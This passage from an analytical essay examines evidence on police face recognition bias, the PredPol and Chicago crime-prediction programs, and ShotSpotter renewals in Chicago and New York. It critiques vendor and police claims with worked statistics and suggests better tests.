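Few people outside the police and the Home Office could take part in that argument. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports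 that in early 2025, a few months after the threshold went back down, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a suitable image.

The Home Office replied that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every candidate, and that they must find other evidence before they act. It added that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm and asked the inspectorate to investigate. The police chiefs' documents also say that, as of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. That is reassuring only if forces would have noticed and reported them, a weakness it shares with ShotSpotter's 97 percent figure.

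Cognitec responded that the Home Office was using old software. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and the company told Biometric Update that later upgrades had made matching more accurate and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). NIST measured some of this improvement between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions, when the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 to 0.5 percent. However, the algorithm in Cognitec's current product is newer than the one NIST tested, so buyers still have to rely on the company's own claims about how well it works.

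### The replacement

The new algorithm comes from Idemia, which won an open competition that included tests by the Home Office. NPL also tested the algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test, the software can search with high accuracy at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance".

That is a weaker claim than it appears, because in a small test only large differences are statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, Cognitec's software had an FPIR of 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for white people, but NPL judged the variation at that setting too small to be significant. Cognitec's software could therefore have met the same standard. The 1.2 percent rate could rise to 7 percent in a database with six times as many Black women.

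NPL treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system can therefore pass more easily when the test has fewer volunteers. A buyer could instead set the largest difference it would tolerate, say half a percentage point, and require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

By November 2026 the Home Office was making a much stronger claim, describing the new algorithm in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". A test of a few hundred people could not prove that. The Home Office also said forces would be able to introduce the algorithm "from next year", although it had earlier expected the algorithm to be in operation during 2026.

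The same announcement promises a law on police face recognition, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The data protection regulator has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, including that they check their systems for accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

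### Cameras that scan crowds

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it. The watchlist is far smaller than the national database, which reduces false matches, but the base rate is very low because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and published their review in 2019. They could assess 42 matches:

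| What happened after the match | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was right | 8 |
| Officers checked the person's identity and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |

Officers confirmed that 8 of the 42 matches, or 19 percent, were correct. If the four matched people whom officers lost in the crowd were also on the watchlist, the figure would be 29 percent. Human review helped because operators rejected 16 matches before anyone approached the person. But of the 22 people whose identity officers then checked, 14 had been misidentified.

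The Metropolitan Police preferred to divide the errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. Both calculations are legitimate. The police figure shows how likely a passerby was to trigger a false match, and Fussey and Murray's shows how much an officer should have trusted a match.

Live systems have improved since then. NPL (2023) tested the NEC software used by the London and South Wales forces. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reports that the software has settings with no statistically significant difference between groups. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes NPL's later test of another live system, using the same method and dataset. These tests don't guarantee good results on the street. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible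 accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

In a recent trial, London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). That is about one five-hundredth of the error rate the Metropolitan Police calculated in 2019. But the system was of little use in the trial, which cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests.

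The Home Office cites a more successful pilot in Croydon, south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Its announcement doesn't give the number of faces scanned or the number of false alerts, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The Home Office also reports that crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the cameras caused the drop.

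A false alert can be serious for the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, took the Metropolitan Police to court after live face recognition cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

### What officers do with a match

For searches of the national database, the main safeguard is the officer who reviews the candidates. The inspection that the Home Office asked for found in November 2026 that this safeguard sometimes fails. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and made too few other checks, and forces failed to record some searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. If nobody records why a person became a suspect, a wrongful arrest is hard to trace back to the software, which weakens the argument that forces have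 reported no such arrests.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. That percentage doesn't measure how often the software was right. If a third of the suspects were in the database and the software found them all, the right person would appear in 33 of every 74 searches that returned a possible match. In the other 41, the officer would see only innocent people.

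In the best-known failure of human review, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A search had matched a poor image from the shop's security video with an old driver's license photo of him. Detectives then showed a photo lineup that included him to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft in person. She picked him out, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

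The lineup added almost no information, though it seemed to corroborate the software's match. The software had selected Robert Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so someone comparing the lineup with that video was likely to select him too. This could happen with any accurate algorithm when the thief isn't in the database.

Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or put them in a photo lineup based on a result without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. Without such audits, wrongful arrests usually become public only when the person can prove they were somewhere else and finds a lawyer. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate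 how often false matches lead to arrests.

New York police made a similar mistake in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams over an incident of public lewdness after a face recognition search. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told The Chief (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*) that police had been looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. The department's procedures include a supervisor's check, but CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that about 8,700 of roughly 26,000 searches went without one. A supervisor who compared only the two faces might have repeated the first officer's mistake, but comparing the men's heights would have exposed it.

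## Did predictive policing software predict or prevent crime?

PredPol, for years the best-known crime prediction software in the United States, predicted where crime would occur better than chance, and in its developers' tests it beat police analysts. The evidence that it prevented crime is much weaker. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, there was almost as much crime on days when officers followed the software's map as on days when they followed an analyst's. Forecasts are harder to check than face matches, because officers who act on a forecast may prevent the crime, and because police compile the records used to score the forecasts.

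### Background risk and aftershocks

PredPol grew out of research by the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Its method assumes that some places always have a lot of crime, and that a burglary or car theft raises the risk of another in the same place for a while, similar to how a large earthquake makes aftershocks likely.

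Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares of 150 by 150 meters and calculate a rate for each square n at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day in the square, and μ is its steady background rate, based on the past year. The sum has one term for each earlier crime there, and tᵢ is when that crime happened. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

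Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary initially adds 0.02 crimes a day to the square's rate, and half of that increase is gone after a week. A quiet square with a background rate of 0.01 and a burglary yesterday has a rate of 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.028. It ranks below a square with a background rate of 0.03 and no recent crime. If the quiet square had also had a burglary three days ago, its rate would be 0.043 and it would rank above the other square.

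Nobody can observe which crimes were aftershocks, so the software starts with a guess at the parameters. It uses them to calculate the probability that each earlier crime triggered each later one, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. In the trial it did this at 4 a.m. every day. It then ranked the squares and mapped the top 20 for each shift, and officers were supposed to visit them when they weren't answering calls. The software used the type, place and time of past crimes but no information about individuals.

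### The company's claims

PredPol made claims about both its software's accuracy and its effect on crime. According to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013), PredPol claimed on a web page titled "Proven Results" that the software had "Predicted twice as much crime as experienced crime analysts". The company's press release, *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities* (2014), credited "dramatic reductions in crime" largely to PredPol and listed a 20 percent drop in Los Angeles's Foothill division, 19 percent in Atlanta, and a 32 percent drop in burglaries in Alhambra, California.

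Figures like these can easily arise without the software. The Foothill figure compares January 2013 with January 2014. During the trial a year or two earlier, Foothill had about 5.6 of the targeted crimes a day, or about 170 a month. At that level, chance alone would typically make one January differ from the next by about 11 percent. The press release also highlights "a day without crime" in Foothill. If that means a day without any of the targeted crimes, chance would produce one or two such days a year.

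Crime often falls after a city adopts a new tool during an unusually bad period, because such periods tend to end. This may have happened in Santa Cruz, California, an early customer. According to the Santa Cruz Police Department's *Predictive Policing 5 Month Overview* (2011), burglaries were heading for a record in the first half of 2011 and were 20 percent lower on average in the five months after police started using the software. The department was also comparing different seasons. It called its analysis preliminary and planned a full evaluation with university researchers.

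PredPol's best evidence of this kind came from Atlanta. *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* reports that crime fell by 7 and 9 percent in the two zones that used the software first, while it rose in three of the other four zones and stayed flat in the last. The comparison with zones that didn't have the software strengthens the evidence, but two zones are a small sample, and the results could reflect whatever led police to start with those two.

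### The developers' trial

Mohler and colleagues tested accuracy by having the software and a police analyst each choose 20 boxes per shift and counting the crimes that fell inside. In two districts of Kent, England, officers received neither set of boxes. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day which map officers would get, and the researchers scored the other one. This is a good design because patrols could not affect the boxes being scored.

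| Area | Software | Analyst | Map of the past week's crimes | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of all the targeted crimes. The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many of these crimes as the analysts did, so the claim on PredPol's website has some support. But 95 percent of the crimes in Southwest happened outside the software's boxes. The analysts were also not a demanding benchmark, since none of them did significantly better than a map that only counts the past seven days' crimes.

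The software's boxes also hardly moved. On average, 97 percent were in the same place the next day and 62 percent a month later, compared with 27 percent and 3 percent of the Southwest analyst's boxes. Much of the software's advantage may therefore have come from using a year of data instead of a week. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar model beat long-term maps of homicide. In this trial, they did not compare the software with a map of the past year's crimes, which a police department could make for almost nothing.

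To test prevention, the researchers used 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day a random draw gave all the officers in a division either the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The simplest way to analyze such a trial is to compare the number of crimes on the two kinds of day, which the paper doesn't do. Its tables contain the necessary counts:

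| Division | Crimes per day with the software's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Crime was about 1 percent lower on days assigned to the software than on days assigned to the analysts, with a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points. The trial therefore doesn't show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did, though a modest benefit is still possible.

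The well-known figure of 7.4 percent comes from a different calculation. Mohler and colleagues looked at how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes. On days assigned to the software, each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. Officers averaged roughly 620 minutes a day in the boxes, which works out at 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division. That is 7.4 percent below the 58 crimes a week estimated for a division if officers had spent no time in the boxes.

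The random draw chose the map but not how long officers patrolled. They visited boxes in their spare time, so a day with a lot of crime could leave them less time to visit. More patrol time would then go with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody. If this problem affected both kinds of day equally, comparing them would remove it. On the analysts' days, 1,000 minutes of patrol went with 0.47 fewer crimes, compared with 0.98 fewer on the software's days. The difference of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be chance, even though the paper reports that the effect was statistically significant only for the software.

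Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their five co-authors sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the company ties. They don't make its results wrong, but an independent team might have presented the comparison of days first. When the advocacy group Upturn reviewed the software, it knew of no independent analysis of it.

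CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated programs, rates the method "Promising" based on this trial alone. It describes the 7.4 percent as a reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' predictions. A police chief who relied on that summary would think the software had outperformed the analysts by 7.4 percent, which the trial did not find.

### Plainfield, New Jersey

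*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 article by The Markup, a US news organization that investigates technology, examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people. Each forecast was for one type of crime in a box about 500 feet wide during one police shift in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a crime that someone later reported.

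The reporters had predictions for 38 places but could use only Plainfield's. Geolitica argued that patrolling a box deters crime. If so, when officers visit a box and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented a crime. To measure accuracy, the reporters needed boxes that officers had not visited, and only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records to identify them. Officers there had entered 129 of 23,760 boxes during the relevant shift, and officials said those visits were coincidences.

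The Markup widened the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favored the software. It also repeated the analysis with the visited boxes included, which made little difference, and published its code and data so anyone can check the count. The main limitation is that many crimes are never reported to the police. In a 2019 national survey, only 41 percent of victims of violent crime said they had reported it, so the real success rate was probably higher.

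Geolitica did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, had by then hired Geolitica's engineers and was taking over its customers, but it said it had not bought the prediction software. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the software's first year and $15,500 for an extension, but police captain David Guarino said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and described a robbery 10 feet from a predicted location. Guarino wasn't familiar with the robbery.

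### Was the software better than chance?

A success rate under half a percent sounds worthless, but it has to be compared with what was possible. Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, a little over one a day, while the software issued 80 boxes a day. If every crime had fallen in exactly one box, the success rate would still have been only 1.4 percent. (It could have been somewhat higher, because some shifts overlapped and one crime could match two boxes.)

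The data also allow a comparison with boxes placed at random:

chance of a match = crimes of that type per day × length of a shift in days / number of boxes in the city

There were 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, or 0.47 a day, and a shift lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes, or 0.47 days. The number of boxes in the city is less certain. The software's boxes appeared at around 360 different locations. If those didn't overlap, they covered the area of about 250 of the wider boxes the reporters used. The city must be at least that large, so the chance of a match was at most 0.47 × 0.47 / 250, or 0.09 percent.

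| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Boxes | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Matches expected by chance, at most | 5 | 7 |
| Actual matches | 32 | About 10 |
| Crimes that fell in a matching box | 20 | 8 |

For robbery and assault, the software did at least six times as well as chance. For burglary, it may have done no better than chance. A larger city would make both results look better. The Markup's conclusion that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

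Beating chance is easy, however, because crime is so concentrated. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of blocks. Someone who marked those blocks on a map would have done about 11 times as well as chance, though with hindsight. Officers usually know such places already. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, whose department was a former customer, wrote in a master's thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

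The forecasts were also too vague to help officers catch anyone. About one in 180 of the robbery and assault boxes matched a crime at some point in a shift of more than 11 hours. An officer who spent 20 minutes in a box, the average length of a recorded patrol, would be there during a matching crime about once in 6,000 visits. The software could still have been useful if brief visits deterred crime, but the Plainfield data can't show whether they did. Police visited 44 of the robbery and assault boxes and nobody reported a matching crime in any of them, but only about 0.25 would have been expected without the visits.

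### Why Los Angeles couldn't tell whether it worked

Los Angeles had used PredPol since 2011 and had far more data than Plainfield, but the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general could not establish whether the software reduced crime. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reported that between 2017 and 2018, the time officers spent in PredPol boxes rose by 41 percent and vehicle-related crime fell by 3 percent.

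Those hours came from a system in which officers entered a code when they arrived at a box and closed the code when they left. PredPol's site calculated the hours from GPS devices in patrol cars, and its totals were very different. In the Devonshire area, officers had logged 3,877 hours and PredPol showed 901, while in the Harbor area officers had logged 9 and PredPol showed 373. Officers could forget to log in or out, but the GPS data had problems too. The most visited box in January 2019, with 458 visits, contained a police facility, so the visits probably included cars parked at work. Five visits apparently lasted more than ten hours, although the officers' logs showed them working elsewhere.

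The inspector general's staff gave up trying to relate patrol time to crime. The GPS data suggest that the program may have had little chance to work. About 74 percent of the 24,247 visits that month lasted less than a minute, and many were probably just cars driving past. The average visit lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 in the trial. Even if the trial's estimate of 7.4 percent were right, it would not apply to patrols this short.

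Seven months later, the police announced changes to the program, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The department no longer has a contract with the company.

### Shreveport's test of two maps

RAND, a research organization, independently evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police built their own statistical model rather than using PredPol. The model estimated the chance of a property crime in each block-sized square over the next month. In 2012, three districts received maps of the high-risk squares, while three similar districts received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols. RAND's evaluation (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

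This was a weak test. With six districts and few crimes in each, the trial could have detected only a large difference. Commanders were supposed to agree on what officers would do in the marked squares but never held the planning meetings, and monthly patrol hours fell by more than 60 percent over the trial. In the first four months, when patrols were most intensive, property crime in two of the prediction districts was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts. There was no significant change in the third.

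The results justify neither a vendor advertising that 35 percent nor a critic citing the overall result as proof that prediction fails. The two successful districts shared a commander, who assigned a dedicated sergeant and chose officers who were keen to take part. Their success might have come from the map, the officers, the extra hours or luck. RAND also found that the predicted squares changed so little that updating them once a month was enough, which makes it less likely that officers learned much from them that they couldn't have learned from an ordinary map.

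### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List, developed with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology and $3.8 million in federal grants, scored people's risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score. In July 2018 that meant 399,412 people. The list included people arrested once for a nonviolent misdemeanor but left out shooting victims who had never been arrested.

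Officers could easily misread the scores. About 16 percent of the people on the list were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at around 95 percent. Because the score combined the risk of being shot with the risk of shooting someone, officers couldn't tell from it whether a person needed protection or investigation. The police used it to help decide whom to refer to social services, and could also use it to help decide whom to target for tougher prosecution.

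Police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone first arrested in 2017 had no score, and someone who had stayed out of trouble kept an old one. The models also counted arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

A RAND study of the first version of the list, published in 2016, found that people on the list were neither more nor less likely to become shooting victims than similar people who weren't on it, but that police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Police responded that they were already using the fifth version. But nobody had evaluated versions two through five, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, so the department had no evidence that they were better.

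Chicago ended the program in November 2019. The ACLU of Illinois said police should never have used the databases, given "a study showing them ineffective". If that refers to RAND's study, it somewhat overstates the finding, because RAND tested only the first version and how police used it.

### Forecasts that affect their own results

If patrols prevent the crimes that software predicts, an accurate forecast looks wrong. In the Southwest division, 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the software's boxes when officers didn't have them and 3.9 percent when they did. Mohler and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that patrols deterred crime. They might be right, but the difference was only eight crimes, 38 instead of 46, and could easily be due to chance.

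Patrols can also make a forecast look right, because officers record offenses they would otherwise have missed. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, and residents of each report 10 cases a week. One week, residents of the first report 11, so the software sends a patrol there, and the officers find 5 more. The software now has 16 cases for the first neighborhood and 10 for the second, so it sends the patrol back. From then on, the records show about 15 cases a week in the first neighborhood and 10 in the second. An evaluator who scored the forecasts against those records would conclude that the software had correctly identified the worse neighborhood.

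The digital rights group EFF's *Predictive Policing* calls this "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The problem is less serious for burglary and car theft than for drug dealing, because victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, so patrols have less influence on those records. Mohler and colleagues chose burglary and vehicle crime for their Los Angeles trial, but PredPol also offered predictions of drug incidents and gang activity in its press release.

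Such errors would affect some neighborhoods more than others. The Markup (2021) found that in 27 of 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted neighborhoods were home to a larger share of the area's low-income households. The forecasts weren't necessarily wrong, because those neighborhoods may also have had more crime. In 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted places were about the same on days with and without a prediction, so the forecasts don't seem to have produced many arrests, at least in the short run.

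Predictions about people have the same problem. Chicago's score rose with arrests for weapons and violence, and an arrest for a shooting counted as a successful prediction. If police watched high scorers more closely and arrested more of them, the model would have looked more accurate and those people's scores might have risen, even if they were no more violent than before.

A police department can deal with the first problem by withholding some forecasts at random. Each shift, the software would choose its boxes as usual but show officers only half of them. Crimes in the hidden boxes measure accuracy, and the difference in crime between hidden and visible boxes measures prevention. The department should also count crimes in the surrounding streets, in case offenders move there.

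Measuring accuracy this way is quick, but measuring prevention takes a lot of data. If 0.56 percent of hidden boxes matched a crime, as for robbery and assault in Plainfield, detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about 125,000 boxes. Plainfield had about 19 robbery and assault boxes a day, so the test would last almost 18 years there. Los Angeles received about 1,000 boxes a day for all crime types and could have finished the test in around four months if its match rate was similar, though repeated boxes in the same places would make the test longer.

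To deal with the second problem, the department can score forecasts only against crimes that the public reported. That requires a record of who reported each crime, which the Plainfield data lacked. For crimes that victims seldom report, a survey of residents about crimes they have experienced would be a better check than police records.

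## Why did agencies buy and renew without testing?

Police can test gunshot detectors, face recognition and crime forecasts at modest cost, but neither Chicago nor New York appears to have tested ShotSpotter before committing tens of millions of dollars to it. Officials could buy and extend the system without a test, and the police departments that wanted it also judged whether it worked. The secrecy of its vendor, SoundThinking, made outside checks harder, but it wasn't the main obstacle, because both cities could have learned a lot from their own records.

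### Chicago's borrowed contract

Chicago installed gunshot detectors alongside police cameras in 2003 and later decided they were "too expensive and ineffective", according to a news report that the city's Office of Inspector General cites. In 2012 police tried gunshot detection again, putting ShotSpotter sensors in parts of four districts, and the superintendent said the technology had improved "dramatically".

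In August 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract with ShotSpotter covering 12 police districts and about 100 square miles, which made it the company's largest customer. The city did not hold a competition, because an ordinance lets its chief procurement officer base a contract on one that another government has already awarded. Chicago used a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had signed in January 2017 after inviting proposals. This saves months of work and makes sense for patrol cars, which run equally well in both cities. But a gunshot detector's accuracy depends on local buildings, noise and sensor spacing, so even a thorough test in Louisville would have been weak evidence of how accurate the system would be in Chicago.

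The contract ran until August 2021, but police asked for an extension in November 2020, and in December the city used an option to add two years. By then, police could have used the city's dispatch records to count alerts and reports of probable gun crimes without SoundThinking's help. The inspector general's monthly figures from those records show that officers answered 27,493 alerts from January through October 2020 and filed 2,668 such reports, or about 10 percent.

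Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center published a similar count in May 2021. The inspector general's report came out on August 24, five days after the original contract would have expired. By then the city had committed itself until August 2023, and police had asked for approval to pay 5 percent more per square mile each year.

### New York's missed trials

The New York police's 2014 agreement covered five areas, about 15 square miles in all, for one year, and could have served as a trial. But the company says it first deployed the system there in 2015, and police added three more areas that August, before the system could have run for a full year. A second agreement in 2016 expanded coverage to about 60 square miles, and later amendments expanded it to 90.

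Each expansion was a chance to run a good experiment at little extra cost. Police could have listed more areas than they could cover at once, drawn lots to decide which got sensors first, and compared those areas with the ones still waiting. Instead, according to the New York City Comptroller, they started with the places that had the most confirmed shootings. That is sensible if the sensors work, but it makes their effect hard to measure, because shootings often fall after an unusually bad period even without sensors.

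In 2021 police renewed the contract for three years, which added $22 million and brought its total to $54.6 million. They also added a performance standard, but its formula counts a false alert as a success.

The New York City Comptroller's auditors gave police a draft of their audit in November 2023, more than a year before the contract expired. The final version, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), advised police not to renew without a more thorough evaluation. It reports that police called an evaluation before the renewal period "not feasible". That was reasonable for a study of whether ShotSpotter reduces shootings, which can take years, but police could have done quicker checks. The auditors had already compared response times for one month by matching two existing sets of police records. With 940 alerts a month, police could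 also have collected a random sample of 385 recordings in less than two weeks and had experts review them.

### Records that nobody kept

New York police had the data to calculate what share of alerts they confirmed, but they didn't do so. They told the auditors that the true share might be higher because evidence sometimes turns up later, but they didn't track later evidence either. They kept officers' arrival times in one data set and incident closing times in another. The auditors had to match the two by hand to find that officers had spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they could not confirm.

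Chicago's records were worse. One alert in six had no recorded outcome. Officers who stopped someone after an alert were supposed to write the alert's ten-digit event number on their report. In about 80 percent of the cases that the inspector general's staff could match, officers didn't write the full number, and often wrote only the last five digits. The staff had to reconstruct the numbers before they could link a stop to an alert.

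Measurements from before installation are harder to recover than missing outcomes. The Conversation reports that Detroit's public records of 911 calls go back far enough to compare the years before and after the sensors were installed. But the number of calls is an unreliable measure of gunfire. A city could get a better baseline by recording alerts for a few weeks before acting on them, though officers would then miss some real shootings.

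### What the company keeps to itself

SoundThinking treats its raw audio and algorithms as proprietary. It also doesn't tell New York police exactly where its sensors are, which makes it harder for them to plan a live-fire test that includes the least favorable spots.

Some of this secrecy protects residents. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University's law school reviewed the system's privacy risks at the company's request. It saw a small risk that someone could use the microphones to eavesdrop. Its recommendations included storing less audio, keeping sensor locations secret, and refusing requests and subpoenas for recordings. These measures protect well against eavesdropping but also keep evidence from researchers and defendants. Sharing only short clips with a city's experts would respect both concerns.

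Police departments have kept data from the public too. According to an opinion article in City Limits, Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, obtained nine years of New York's data through a records request. Police had confirmed 16.57 percent of alerts over that period. When the comptroller recommended publishing such figures regularly, police objected that people unfamiliar with the data "could misinterpret the information". That risk is real, since both sides of the debate have misused confirmation rates, but police could have published the figures with an explanation.

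### The department as judge

Even an honest police department can be a poor judge of its own equipment. Officers are likely to remember an alert that led them to a victim and forget the alerts that led them to empty streets. The department also has to justify the money it has already spent.

When the auditors asked New York police for a standard that took unconfirmed alerts into account, the police argued that officers who respond to an alert discourage crime by being there, though they admitted that the effect "is difficult to quantify". By that reasoning, a false alert is about as useful as a true one, so no error rate could count against the system. If the argument were correct, the city could get the same benefit without paying for microphones by sending officers to street corners in the same neighborhoods. British police chiefs reasoned similarly when they judged a face recognition threshold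 by how many possible matches it produced.

Detroit has been stricter with community groups than with its police. Its Shot Stoppers program pays local organizations to prevent violence and renews their grants depending on whether homicides and nonfatal shootings fall in their areas. That test is crude, but the city set it in advance. Tian An Wong, who studied ShotSpotter in Detroit, argued that the police's request to renew the system was not based on a rigorous review of its impact.

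The low price may also discourage scrutiny. Phoenix's new contract for FireFLY costs up to $1.2 million a year, about 0.1% of the $1.1 billion police budget, and a council reviewing a budget that size has little time for such a small item. Yet three experts, each spending five minutes per recording on 385 recordings, would need only about 96 hours combined to produce a better accuracy figure than any city has now.

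### Who gets blamed?

Cancelling is politically riskier than renewing. A false alert takes up half an hour of an officer's time, and few people hear about it. But if a victim lies undiscovered after the city has switched off its sensors, the case may be on the evening news. At a Chicago hearing in October 2026, council member Emma Mitts said, "We cannot allow a life to be lost" (quoted in Hecke, 2026, *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*).

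Hecke runs CWB Chicago, a local crime news site critical of Mayor Brandon Johnson. By Election Day, the site had counted 98 cases since the September 2024 shutdown in which shooting victims in formerly covered areas seemed to wait a long time for help (Hecke, 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). Victims died in 61 percent of these cases, compared with about 21 percent of all shootings in the city that year.

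The comparison exaggerates the harm. People whom nobody reports and who can't call for help themselves are likely to have severe wounds, so their death rate would be high even with sensors. CWB Chicago would need to count similar cases from the years when ShotSpotter was on. But its list is still a reason to investigate, because even a few avoidable deaths could justify the fees. About 60 of the 98 cases were fatal. Suppose ShotSpotter would have detected 80 percent of those shootings, and faster help would have saved a given share of the victims:

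lives saved = 60 × 0.8 × share saved by faster help

If the share is one in ten, the sensors would have saved about five lives in 25 months. At the 2018 contract price of $11 million a year, that is roughly $5 million per life, less than half the $11.4 million at which US environmental regulators value a life. If the share is one in fifty, the sensors would have saved one life for about $23 million. Chicago's mayor and council have argued for two years without knowing the share, which doctors could estimate by reviewing the victims' medical records.

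### The case for renewing anyway

A police department can reasonably buy a gunshot detector that is often wrong. Police already respond to 911 calls about gunfire without knowing how many are accurate, and nobody called 911 about roughly a quarter of the confirmed shootings for which records exist. An alert is worth answering if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the value of finding a real shooting, exceeds the cost of sending officers.

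In June 2023, New York police confirmed 122 alerts as shootings, and about 33 of those had no matching 911 call. Fees were roughly $611,000 a month, or about $18,500 for each confirmed shooting the city would probably not have heard about otherwise. That doesn't include the 427 hours of patrol time. The price could be worth it if an alert helps police rescue a victim or find a casing that links two murders, but not if they find only a casing that no detective ever uses. The true price per shooting is probably lower because some unconfirmed alerts were also real gunfire, though shootings that leave no trace are less useful to know about.

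Residents of the affected neighborhoods may accept that bargain. In September 2026 the research organization NORC polled 1,108 Chicago adults for WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Sixty-nine percent thought a detection system would help police respond faster, and 59 percent thought it would send them to incidents where nobody had fired a gun. Many people evidently want the alerts even though they expect mistakes. Support was higher among Black and Latino residents than among white residents, and higher on the South and West Sides, where ShotSpotter's sensors used to be, than on the North Side.

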